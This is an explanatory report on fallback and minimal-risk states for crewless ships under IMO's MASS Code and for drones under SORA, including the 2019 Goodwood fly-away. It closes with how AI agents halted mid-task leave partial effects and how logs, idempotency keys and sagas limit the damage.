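The main international text on such ships is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). IMO adopted it in May 2026, and it has applied since 1 July. It is voluntary, so it uses "should" where a binding code would use "shall". It covers cargo ships within the scope of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which generally means those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.

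Under the code, each automated system has an ODD, much as in a car, and the ship as a whole has an operational envelope. The envelope describes what the ship can do and under what limits, including the area, the weather, the traffic, the quality of the link to shore and the division of work between people and software. If one radar stops working but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is only in a "degraded state".

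If the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a "predefined state" that the code calls a fallback state. The fallback response is the set of actions and procedures to "enter into, safely stay within, and eventually recover from" that state, so a plan that ends with the ship at anchor is incomplete because it leaves out recovery. A ship in a fallback state may still be under way, whereas SAE's minimal risk condition for cars is a "stopped condition".

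These definitions closely follow ISO's vocabulary, *Ships and marine technology* (2022), also known as ISO/TS 23860. Before IMO settled its wording, the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) had compared ISO's terms with other sources in its *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024). ISO also calls the set of all a ship's fallback states its "fallback space".

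ISO says it avoided the name ODD for the operational envelope partly because the envelope includes operation under human control. SAE calls it the fallback when the driver of a Level 3 car takes over. But a ship is still operating normally when a remote operator takes over, if the envelope provides for it, so handing over to the remote centre is often the step before a fallback. ISO also lists reduced communications among the "tolerable events" that a ship can be designed to handle within its envelope.

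Under both texts, being in a fallback state should also not result in an "intolerable risk". A car's minimal risk condition has no such limit, so a fallback state is closer to a safe state as Stolte and colleagues define it. A ship drifting towards rocks is not in a fallback state just because it has no better option. Under the code, it is in an "unsafe state" if the danger could directly cause an accident. The limit is vague, though, because the code defines intolerable risk only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

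DNV, a classification society (a company that checks ships against technical rules), uses the term "minimum risk condition" in its guideline DNV-CG-0264, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), for the state a ship enters when it can no longer operate normally. A 2019 report by DNV GL, as the company was then called, sets out the idea alongside "normal operations" and "abnormal situations". In practice the term means much the same as "fallback state", and a ship can have several of either. But "minimum" suggests the lowest risk within reach, while IMO's wording concerns whether that risk is low enough. DNV can use its guideline to assess a design if the flag state (the country whose flag the ship flies) agrees.

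If the ship's situation deteriorates beyond its fallback states, a contingency plan applies. *Comments on document MSC 109/5* (2024), submitted by the Republic of Korea and the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), proposed colours for the states on either side of this boundary. A ship in a yellow fallback state tries to return to its envelope and prepares for the situation to get worse. A ship in a red accident state cannot return, or has had an accident that could severely affect its seaworthiness, and follows its emergency procedures. The adopted code keeps this boundary but does not use the colours.

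The code's chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance, although under the code's own definitions this would usually be a degraded state. A designer who followed that passage might count a slower but otherwise normal voyage as one of the ship's fallback states and end up with too few real ones.

### Which functions need a fallback, and who can start it

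Fallback states belong to the ship as a whole, not to each function. But a fallback is possible only if the functions it relies on keep working, so the code sets expectations for several of them:

| Function or event | What the code calls for |
|---|---|
| Navigation | Another safe way to operate the ship if the navigation system fails |
| Link to shore | Monitoring, and a fallback state when necessary |
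| Remote centre | No unsafe state on the ship if the centre fails or restarts |
| Fire | Continued control, or a fallback state, if one compartment linked to the ship's control burns |
| Electrical power | Enough to maintain the ship in its fallback states |
| Stability | Continuous monitoring, including during a fallback |
| Anchors | Automatic or remote operation during a fallback |

Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Holding position and continuing to a waiting area both need propulsion, so one engine failure could rule out both. Anchoring could be an independent alternative if the anchor can be released without the main power supply and the water is not too deep.

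The ship's own systems should be able to start the fallback, and the crew and the remote operators responsible for the ship should be able to override those systems. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. The ship should notify the crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state.

A fallback can also protect a ship if an intruder takes over its control centre. A separate mechanism should then shut down the centre's communications and control, and the ship enters a fallback state until a secure centre or someone on board can take control. Because the system has to stop accepting commands from the centre that normally has authority over it, it needs a reliable way to tell that something is wrong there.

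The wording on anchors allows automatic *or* remote operation, so a ship would appear to comply even if only a remote operator could release its anchor. That operator could not release it if the link failed. Another provision probably closes this gap by asking for machinery that supports the ship's fallback states and tolerates a lost connection. An authority assessing a crewless ship should still check that the anchor works without the link.

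### What a master ashore can be responsible for

Each ship should have one human master who is responsible for it at all times, whether people or software are steering. The master may work from a remote centre, but should be on board if anyone else is, so a ship with a master ashore is normally empty. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time. Each should have enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking over.

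The master should also have the means to intervene when necessary. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary of the meeting that adopted the code, lists this as a condition for the master to be ashore. Similarly, the remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the automated functions, with sufficient information and ample time to do so, though the code gives no figure for "ample".

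If the link is lost, the master remains responsible but cannot see what the ship is doing, receive its alerts or change its course. Under the code, the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, which makes such a loss less likely. If the connection still fails, the ship's systems should put it into a fallback state when necessary. In a security incident, the ship should be able to stay in that state until secure communications return.

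The master can still influence the outcome, but only beforehand. The navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan that the master has not approved, so a master could reject a route with no suitable waiting area or delay entering a fairway until a strong current eases. ISO compares such instructions, which software later applies, to the standing orders that a master on a conventional ship gives the crew. The comparison is useful but limited, because an officer who is unsure about a standing order can wake the master, while software on a ship without a link cannot get clarification from anyone.

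Engineers design the fallback states, and the flag state assesses them when it approves the ship, possibly years before a particular master takes command. It seems fair to hold the master responsible for taking the ship into a fairway in bad conditions, but harder to justify holding the master responsible for a flaw in the fallback design. The code makes the master responsible for safe operation "at all times" without distinguishing between these cases, so a court may have to distinguish them.

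A remote centre may also operate several ships. Each ship needs its own document setting out minimum staffing, and the centre needs an overall plan for its watches. The code sets no maximum number of ships for one master or operator. If a satellite network fails, several ships could lose their links at once, much as San Francisco's robotaxis all needed help at the same time. The ships would have to manage by themselves until the network returned, and the operators would then have several to recover.

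### A lost link in a fairway

Suppose an empty cargo ship, 120 metres long, is moving at 8 knots along a fairway 200 metres wide. The current pushes it to the right at 0.5 metres per second, or about one knot. COLREG requires ships in a narrow channel to keep as near to the right-hand edge as is safe and practicable. This ship's right side is 60 metres from that edge. The ship's envelope requires a working link in the fairway. These figures and the plan below are illustrative.

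The certificate of a ship approved under the code comes with a record that lists its fallback states, the conditions for entering each one and the planned response. If there are several, the record should also show the order in which they apply. For this ship, it might contain:

| | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback state A | The link is lost, but the ship can still navigate | Continue at 6 knots to a waiting area and anchor there |
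| Fallback state B | The link is lost and the engine or steering fails | Signal that the ship cannot manoeuvre, and anchor at once |
| Contingency plan | The anchor does not hold, or the ship runs aground | Call for tugs by radio and prepare the towing gear |

The main link fails, and the backup does not respond. After 30 seconds without contact, the ship's system treats the link as lost and enters state A. An alarm goes off in the remote centre because the ship's regular messages have stopped. The operators telephone the local traffic service, while the ship automatically transmits a radio warning that does not depend on the lost link.

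The waiting area is 2.4 kilometres ahead. At 6 knots, the ship must point about 9 degrees into the current, and it arrives after about 13 minutes. It then slows down, drops anchor and shows the signals of an anchored ship. If anchoring takes another six minutes, the ship reaches its final state about 20 minutes after the link failed, without any action by the master.

If the ship had simply stopped its engine when the link failed, it would have had much less time. As it lost speed, the current would have pushed it sideways:

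*drift distance = speed of the current × time*

At 0.5 metres per second, the ship drifts 30 metres per minute and reaches the edge of the fairway after two minutes. Over the 13 minutes it took to reach the waiting area, it would drift 390 metres if nothing stopped it. Wind could increase or reduce the drift.

Suppose the engine fails halfway to the waiting area. The ship switches to state B and takes three minutes to slow down enough and get the anchor to hold. In the worst case, the full current acts on the ship from the start, and the ship drifts 90 metres and ends up 30 metres outside the fairway. The plan works only if the anchor holds within two minutes or the current is weaker than about 0.33 metres per second. The operator could make that current a limit in the ship's envelope, or have a tug accompany the ship when the current is stronger. Either measure must be in place before the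 ship enters the fairway.

While the ship is drifting, other ships need to know that it cannot avoid them. COLREG has a signal for a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. Other ships generally have to keep out of its way. At night the vessel shows two red lights, one above the other and visible from all directions. By day it shows two black balls in a vertical line, which a machine has to hoist if the ship has no crew.

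In state A, the ship should not use this signal, because it can still keep out of the way of others. Under the collision rules, losing contact with the master does not in itself make a ship "not under command". But a ship that only a remote operator could steer could qualify as soon as its link failed. The code calls for a ship to notify its crew and remote operators of a fallback, but has no general signal for telling other ships. The captain of a nearby ferry would see an ordinary cargo ship that had slowed down, and might only learn by radio that nobody was supervising it.

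When the link returns, someone has to decide whether the ship can leave the waiting area. The code calls for a predefined, testable recovery procedure but does not specify who must approve the departure. The master has to approve any new voyage plan, but if the plan has not changed, the ship could in principle continue by itself once it is back within its envelope. That may be reasonable after a brief satellite outage, but not after an engine failure that nobody has examined.

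IMO may still fill this gap before the rules become binding. IMO set out its next steps in *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). In December 2026, the Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish the working group that will plan a trial period for gathering experience with the code. Work on the mandatory version is planned for 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV describes the 2032 date as the earliest possible and reports that the committee may have to revisit the timetable. It also notes that the mandatory code can go ahead before the trial period is complete. Governments could then make the fallback rules binding with little evidence of how ships behave when their links fail.

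## Drones: a programmed response when the link is lost

When a drone's radio link fails, the remote pilot cannot steer it, so it follows its programmed response. The pilot therefore has to carry out most of the fallback duty before take-off, by choosing the settings and checking that they suit the route and the weather. A ship that loses its link to shore can often anchor and wait, but a drone with rotors stays up only while its motors run, and its battery may last just a few more minutes.

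### What the drone does without its pilot

Suppose a four-rotor drone, 1.5 metres across, is inspecting a power line two kilometres from its pilot. It flies at 15 metres per second, 80 metres above the ground, and has enough charge for another five and a half minutes. Its program might run as follows (all figures are illustrative):

| Step | When it starts | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The signal stops | Keeps its course and speed for 3 seconds |
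| Hold | Still no signal | Hovers for 30 seconds while the radio tries to reconnect |
| Return | Still no signal | Flies back to its take-off point at a preset height |
| Diversion | Too little charge to get back | Flies to a nearer landing site chosen before the flight |
| Landing | It reaches either site | Descends and stops its motors |
| Termination | It cannot stay within its permitted airspace | Cuts its motors and falls |

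In calm air, the flight back takes 133 seconds and the descent, at 2 metres per second, takes another 40. Including the timer and the hold, the drone lands after 206 seconds with two minutes of charge left. Against a headwind of 8 metres per second, the flight back takes 286 seconds, and the battery runs out while the drone is still almost 60 metres above the landing site. Without the hold, it would land with about one second of charge left. On a windy day, the pilot therefore needs to program a nearer landing site, because nobody can add one after the link is lost.

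The timer is a similar compromise. The drone covers 45 metres without supervision during those three seconds, but a much shorter timer would interrupt the flight for every harmless dropout. The return height also has to clear everything on the way back, including new obstacles such as a recently erected crane.

The return also depends on the drone's navigation. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes an earlier accident in which a drone reverted to manual flight after a "GPS Compass" error. By the time the pilot realised it was not responding to the return command, the drone was out of sight. It drifted with the wind, hit the roof of a house and fell into a garden.

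If the link comes back while the drone is flying home, the pilot can resume control. A sensible design would return control only on the pilot's deliberate command, because a link that has just failed may fail again.

### When a lost link becomes a loss of control

European operators who want to fly in the "specific" category, which covers medium-risk flights, can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to show that a flight is safe enough. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities from many countries, set out version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added this version to its guidance through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) and left version 2.0 in force. EASA's collected drone rules have included version 2.5 since their June 2026 revision,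 according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules for unmanned aircraft*.

SORA distinguishes contingency procedures from emergency procedures. Contingency procedures are for an abnormal situation, in which the standard procedures no longer work but nobody is in immediate danger. They should either return the flight to normal or end it safely. Emergency procedures are for a loss of control, which JARUS defines as a situation that no contingency procedure could handle or whose outcome "highly relies on providence". They are meant to regain control or to minimise the hazards until the flight ends. A separate emergency response plan covers what to do next, such as calling the fire brigade.

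If a drone loses its link and flies home along its programmed route, the situation is abnormal and the return is a contingency procedure. If the drone leaves that route and the pilot cannot control it, the operator has lost control of the flight, even if the aircraft is still over the empty field where it started.

Under SORA, the remote crew should carry out the emergency procedures, with or without help from automated functions. The crew should start them as soon as the drone reaches the boundary of its permitted airspace, and may start earlier if recovery is impossible, for example after a loss of propulsion. But without a working link, the crew can do little except warn other people, unless it has an independent way to reach the aircraft.

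The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. SORA grades flights from I to VI by how much assurance they need. According to Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document in the register of Estonia's transport authority, SORA assumes that a level II operation loses control less than once in 100 flight hours. At a rate of one loss per 100 hours, the target would allow fewer than one death per 10,000 losses of control, so safety at this level depends heavily on where the drone comes down.

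### Room to stop and room to fall

SORA requires the operator to plan three zones. In normal flight, the drone stays inside the flight geography. The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography, and a drone that strays into it should turn back. These two zones make up the operational volume. The third zone, the ground risk buffer, is the area on the ground around the operational volume where the drone should come down if it leaves the contingency volume.

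The contingency volume has to be wide enough for the drone to stop after somebody, or some device, has reacted. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a commercial tool based on guidance from Germany's aviation authority, uses this formula:

*width = position errors + speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × g × tan(tilt angle))*

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The last term is the stopping distance of a drone that brakes by leaning backwards, and a steeper lean shortens that distance.

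The simplest rule for the buffer is 1:1, which BRM's *Ground risk buffer*, a drone company's glossary entry, describes as a buffer at least as wide as the flight height. The Finnish authority's guidance, Traficom's *SORA risk assessment*, treats 1:1 as a minimum. Training slides from EASA list a second method, based on the path of a falling object:

*distance fallen sideways = speed × √(2 × height ÷ g)*

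Suppose the inspection drone can tilt by 30 degrees, its position errors add up to 7 metres, and the reaction time is two seconds. The operator adds 20 metres to the planned height of 80 metres to allow for altimeter error and for stopping an unintended climb, so the drone might fall from 100 metres. The second column shows a faster drone with otherwise the same characteristics.

| | 15 m/s | 30 m/s |
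|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 7 m | 7 m |
| Reaction | 30 m | 60 m |
| Stopping | 20 m | 79 m |
| Width of contingency volume | 57 m | 146 m |
| Buffer by the 1:1 rule | 100 m | 100 m |
| Buffer by the falling-object method | 68 m | 135 m |

The 1:1 rule is more cautious than the falling-object method at 15 metres per second but less cautious at 30. The two methods give the same answer at about 22 metres per second from this height. The falling-object method is also an approximation, because it ignores air resistance and wind. The drone's three-second timer is also too long for this plan. If the link fails as the drone heads for the edge of the flight geography, the drone needs 72 metres to stop but has only 57.

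A parachute softens the impact but can enlarge the buffer. A drone descending from 100 metres at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it 160 metres in that time.

Operators have a reason to keep the buffer small. SORA bases a flight's ground risk class on the drone's size and speed and on the highest population density in the operational volume or the buffer. For the inspection drone, farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre gives class 4. If a wider buffer takes in part of a village with 400 people per square kilometre, the class rises to 5, and the operator may have to provide more evidence. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, requires applicants to explain how they determined the size of each zone.

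### Destroying the aircraft to protect people below

Flight termination deliberately ends the flight, usually by cutting the motors. It can be a minimal risk condition in a broad sense, since a wreck on the ground is stable, stopped and no longer a danger to aircraft. The drone is expendable because, unlike a car or a train, it has nobody inside, and SORA excludes flights that carry people.

Even a small drone can kill someone below if it falls. According to an oil and gas industry analysis tool cited by the AAIB, a blunt object of about 5 kg could be fatal after falling three metres.

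Whether to terminate the flight depends on what the drone would otherwise do. Suppose a falling drone kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres, and everybody is outdoors. Over farmland with 40 people per square kilometre, cutting the motors has a 1 in 2,500 chance of killing someone. If the drone can still navigate and has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing on the way home over similar land, the chance of killing someone is 1 in 250,000, which makes termination 100 times as dangerous as returning.

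Now suppose the navigation has failed and the wind is carrying the drone towards a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre. If it comes down there, the chance of a death is 1 in 25, so the crew should terminate the flight while the drone is still over the fields.

Termination is also the worse choice when the drone is above a crowd or a busy road and could fly clear within seconds. A drone that loses power at high speed may fall beyond the buffer, so slowing down first may be better if the controls allow it. Termination over dry crops risks a fire from the lithium battery.

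Waiting is also dangerous, and more so when the aircraft carries more fuel. In May 2020, a 25 kg experimental aircraft flew away during a test in Latvia with enough fuel to fly for 90 hours at about 70 km/h. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's international airport while they searched for it. It was found in a tree 13 days later.

### Goodwood, July 2019

On 4 July 2019, an Australian company demonstrated its Alauda Airspeeder Mk II to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The 95 kg, three-metre drone had four rotors and was a scaled-down version of a planned racing aircraft that would carry a person. After about 65 seconds, the drone stopped responding to the pilot.

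The company had programmed a poor response to a lost link. The controller levelled the aircraft and held the throttle at the last command. Since the drone had been climbing into a turn, it kept climbing, at first at about 10 metres per second. It had no satellite positioning and could not return by itself. The only backup was a "kill switch", a laptop command sent over a separate radio link to stop the motors by cutting the flight controller's power. The pilot alerted the colleague responsible for the switch, who tried it without success.

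The drone rose to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When the battery ran down, it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses and about 700 metres outside its designated area. It hit the ground with 24,800 joules, 310 times the EU open-category limit for drones flown intentionally over uninvolved people. Nobody was hurt, which the AAIB attributed to "providence". SORA uses the same word in its definition of a loss of control.

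The investigators concluded that either radio interference or a fault in the onboard control system had caused the link to fail. They could not establish which, partly because the aircraft carried no recorder. The transmitter was set to one-hundredth of the power used on earlier flights in Australia, and it used a frequency that British rules did not permit for airborne use. The control box came from a second drone that had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected the box's circuit boards in detail.

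The kill switch had worked in a check before take-off, but its link ran in one direction only, so the crew could not tell during the flight that the switch had failed. It was also wired so that a failure left the motors running, whereas a train's emergency brakes come on if their wire breaks. The company had chosen this design so that a faulty switch would not bring down a drone that the pilot could still control. The investigators considered an uncontrolled fall over an empty, closed-off area more acceptable than a fly-away.

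The procedure for a lost signal was also too slow. The pilot was to repeat "DARK" over the radio while spotters moved people away, try to reconnect by walking closer, and then call "kill" if the drone was over clear ground. The display area had a 45-metre safety buffer on the side facing the audience. If a drone left the display area towards the audience at the permitted height of 20 metres and speed of 11 metres per second, someone would have had to cut the power within 2.1 seconds for it to land inside the buffer.

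The AAIB concluded that it would have been safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the link failed. That seems right for this site, with a town on one side and an event with 35,000 visitors on the other. But cutting the power would not have protected the audience completely. The drone reached 25 metres per second, more than twice its limit, and at that speed would have travelled 50 metres while falling from 20 metres. The viewing platform was 75 metres from the display area, but the pilot flew parts of two passes inside that buffer, much closer to the platform.

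In its report to the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) 48 days after the accident, the company claimed that the crew chose not to use the kill switch because the drone was above the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed that this was not what had happened.

The CAA had granted permission the day before the accident without meeting the company or inspecting the aircraft. It relied on a safety case that treated a radio failure as improbable and did not cover what would happen if the kill switch also failed. In one place, the safety case listed a return-home function that the drone did not have. The investigators made 15 safety recommendations, including minimum standards for onboard safety systems and a physical inspection of any drone type new to the CAA.

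Residents reached the wreck first, and it had no warning about its high-voltage battery. The battery was damaged and later became warm, so the company took it apart. The crew's duty therefore continued after the impact until the battery was safe.

### The pilot or the company

Most of the important decisions at Goodwood came before the flight, and the pilot did not make all of them alone. An executive assistant wrote and signed the safety case, but none of the chief executive, the chief pilot and the maintenance controller countersigned it. Yet the company's documents made the chief pilot, who flew the drone that day, responsible for keeping to every limit. He was 22 and had 20 hours of flying experience.

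Under SORA, the operator, usually a company, is responsible for safe operation, including training and procedures. The operator designates one remote pilot in command, who is "charged with the safe conduct of the flight(s)". In the United States, Part 107, the existing rule for small drones, makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for each flight.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a different arrangement, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an overview by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a separate route that would spare qualified operators from applying for case-by-case waivers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), the operating company would have to develop training, keep detailed records, ensure its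 staff are qualified and fit for duty, and put safety and cybersecurity measures in place.

A duty on the company suits a lost link better than a duty on the pilot alone, because the company selects the aircraft and can test its response across many flights. A pilot who receives a drone with a frozen throttle and a one-way kill switch cannot fix either on the morning of the flight. A company duty would still need to leave a named person with the authority to cancel, because somebody has to notice on the day that the wind has risen or that a landing site is full of people. At Goodwood, the pilot skipped a control check after take-off that might have revealed a problem.

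The proposed Part 108 would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. During a programmed return, the remote pilot cannot steer the drone out of the way, so either its onboard systems must detect the other aircraft or that aircraft's pilot must see a small drone in time.

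None of this was binding in late 2026. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the final rule's substance was not yet public. AVweb reported that the review was still under way as the legal deadline of 7 December approached. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that a senior transport official told an industry event that the published proposal "is very much what's coming". The division of duties may therefore change little, but the final wording could still differ.

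### Drones' answers to the five questions

The answers depend on whether the drone can still follow its program:

| | The link is lost, but the drone can navigate | Control is lost |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the fallback? | No signal for a set time | The drone leaves its operational volume, or no contingency procedure can work |
| Who must act? | The onboard system, with settings that the pilot or company chose | An automatic termination system, or the crew over a separate link |
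| How long do they have? | Until the charge or fuel needed to reach a landing site runs out | Often only seconds |
| What end state counts? | Normal flight again, or a landing at a prepared site | The aircraft on the ground within the buffer, even if destroyed |
| Who may release the drone? | The remote pilot, once the link is back or someone has checked the landed drone | The crew makes the wreck safe, and the authority can withdraw permission for further flights |

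Release is usually less urgent for a drone than for a car in a traffic lane. A drone that has landed in a field, rather than on a road or railway, can stay there until someone comes to inspect it.

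## What a minimal risk condition could mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through tools such as databases, browsers and payment services. Anyone with access to the server can halt an agent by ending its program, whereas a drone that loses its link still has to come down somewhere. A halted agent does nothing further, like a parked car, but its earlier actions stay in effect, and some of them are harmless only if another action follows.

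### What a halt leaves behind

| Task | Last change before the halt | What happens if nobody continues |
|---|---|---|
| Move money between two services | Withdrew €5,000 from one account | The money never reaches the other account, and bills due there go unpaid |
| Migrate a database | Converted half of the customer records | Programs that expect a single format fail or save wrong data |
| Rebook a trip | Cancelled the old ticket | The traveller has no ticket while fares rise |
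| Let a contractor repair a server | Gave the contractor administrator rights | The rights remain after the repair |
| Research a market | Started five sub-agents | The sub-agents keep working and spending, and nobody collects their results |

An agent can cause harm by stopping between two actions, even if it is doing nothing risky at that moment. In the simulated airline and shop tasks that *SABER* (2025) analysed, only 14–18% of an agent's steps changed anything outside the agent, and the rest gathered information. A rebooking agent might cancel a ticket and then run ten searches before it buys another. If it halts during any of those searches, the traveller is left without a ticket.

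Pandya, Bland and colleagues make a similar criticism of guardrails in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Guardrails are filters that check an agent's output and block whatever looks unsafe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, a guardrail that blocks its next command can cause a crash.

Stopping can be the wrong response to a failure, as it is late in an airliner's take-off run. Before each take-off, the crew works out a decision speed, which is the highest speed at which they can still stop on the runway if an engine fails. Above it, they have to take off and deal with the fault in the air. For example, an aircraft moving at 75 m/s that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 1,125 metres to stop, so with 900 metres of runway left it would run off the end (illustrative figures).

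Like a pilot, an agent can pass a point after which it has to continue. Once it has deleted the old copy of a database, for example, it can only get back to a usable system by finishing the new one. Pilots work out their limit in advance, but Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that agents often choose the order of their actions while they run, so nobody may have marked the point beforehand.

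### Reversible, compensable and irrevocable actions

After an agent halts, its operator's options depend on the actions it has already taken. An action is reversible if someone can restore the exact earlier state, as with renaming a private file. It is compensable if a new action can offset its effect at an acceptable cost, as a refund offsets a charge. It is irrevocable if neither is possible, as with sending an email that someone has since read.

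*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist, the agent (or whoever it acts for) must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A company that keeps a full history of its web page can restore yesterday's version, but it cannot undo the publication of a customer's address that 500 people have read.

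They sorted 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Their scale runs from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes disclosing information to outsiders. Of the 203 tools above R0, they placed 115 (57%) in R4 and only 31 in R1, the class that requires exact restoration. These are draft labels, and R4 is the default for any call the classifier does not recognise. One of the two authors reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings proposed by an AI. His ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and were higher for another 67, so the draft may overstate what people can undo.

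The class of an action can also change over time. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then made a legitimate change, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the two versions preserved later changes to a different paragraph but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In another test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look almost untouched, but also destroyed a row someone had since added.

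An action is easiest to undo right after it happens, before a free cancellation period expires or a colleague builds on the file. If an operator freezes an agent and waits until Monday morning, some reversible actions may have become only compensable, and some compensable ones irrevocable.

### Did it take effect?

A halted agent may also leave behind an action whose outcome nobody knows. Suppose the agent tries to buy a €2,000 airline ticket and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The request may have got lost, the airline's system may have rejected it, or the airline may have sold the ticket and only the reply got lost. If the agent tries again, the traveller may pay for two tickets, and if it gives up, the traveller may have none.

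Checking whether a booking exists helps, but the first request could still be waiting in a queue. The airline's system might correctly show no booking, then create one a minute later.

Restarting the agent can make this worse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context (its record of the conversation and what it has found out) from the outside world. An operator can always restore an earlier context, but can only partly undo changes in the world. An agent restored to the moment before it bought the ticket has no record of the purchase and may buy another. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists repeated irreversible actions like this among the known failures after a restart.

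### Logs and keys

The usual defence against losing track is to write down each action before taking it. In the system that Perera and colleagues built, a component between the agent and its tools records every call as pending, runs it, and then marks it as completed or failed. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) uses a similar log with the labels "incomplete" and "complete", and traces which later steps depended on one that failed. After a halt, the rebooking agent's log might contain:

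| Entry | Action | Key | Status | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancel the old ticket | K-17 | Completed | Reinstate the ticket for €150 |
| 2 | Buy the new ticket | K-18 | Pending | Cancel the new ticket |

The agent writes the entry before buying the ticket because, in the reverse order, a crash between the two steps would leave a ticket that nobody had on record. If it crashes after writing the entry, there is a record of a pending purchase that may or may not have happened, and somebody can look into it.

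The sample code in *The Rollback Problem* (Badrinarayan, 2026), an article for programmers, saves the instruction for undoing an action only after the action has returned a result. If an airline sells a ticket but its reply never arrives, the program treats the purchase as failed and undoes every earlier action, but does not cancel the ticket.

An agent can use an idempotency key to find out what happened to a pending action, which a log alone does not show. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. The agent attaches a unique key to its request, here K-18, and reuses that key if it has to repeat the request. If the airline has already sold a ticket under K-18, it returns the original confirmation and does not sell another.

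This works only if the airline's system supports keys and still has this one on record. It also fails if a restarted agent writes a new request with a new key, which is a real risk when a language model writes the requests. The program that keeps the log should therefore assign the keys. Badrinarayan recommends instead that the agent describe the result it wants and ordinary software work out what is missing, so that repeating a request for "one ticket for this passenger on this flight" is harmless.

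A log also covers only the actions that pass through the logging system. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer may make changes that the log doesn't record.

### Transactions and sagas

An atomic transaction takes effect as a whole or not at all. Inside a single database, the new records become visible only when the program commits the transaction, so stopping halfway leaves the old records in place. This prevents a half-finished migration if the whole job fits into one transaction, but a very long transaction may block others who need the same records.

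Transactions across several services are more difficult. In a two-phase commit, each service first confirms that it can do its part and reserves what it needs, and a coordinator then signals them all to proceed. If the coordinator fails in between, the services may have to keep their reservations until it returns. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) rejects this method for agents because of its overhead and the risk of blocking. Airlines and hotels are also unlikely to hold a seat or a room because a customer's agent has crashed.

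*Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a separate copy and holds outward-facing actions, such as emails, in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. A halt before that point should leave the outside world unchanged. But an agent sometimes needs a real response to one action before it can continue, such as the arrival time of a flight it has just booked. And a halt after the outbox starts sending can still leave only some of the actions done.

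For tasks that cannot wait, there are sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long-running database work. A saga divides a task into small transactions, each of which commits by itself and has a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order:

*book flight → book hotel → car booking fails → cancel hotel → cancel flight*

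Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. But other people can see the intermediate states and may act on them. For example, if an agent books a hotel's last room and cancels a few minutes later, the hotel may have turned another guest away in the meantime.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compensation can also fail. Whether it works for effects outside the agent's own systems depends on the provider. The hotel's website may be down, or its free cancellation period may have ended. In the pseudocode that Perera and colleagues published, the rollback stops at the first failed compensation and sends the user an error report, without undoing the remaining steps. Their system also assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it would be wrong for a tool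 that sends emails.

A saga may also contain a step that nobody can compensate. After that step the system has to finish, just as the aircraft above its decision speed has to continue its takeoff. Designers can limit the danger by putting the steps that can be compensated first, then the irrevocable one, and after it only steps that the system can safely repeat until they succeed. A migration should therefore build and check the new database before it deletes the old one. The rebooking agent could buy the new ticket before cancelling the old one, if the airline allows both bookings and the traveller can afford both for a while.

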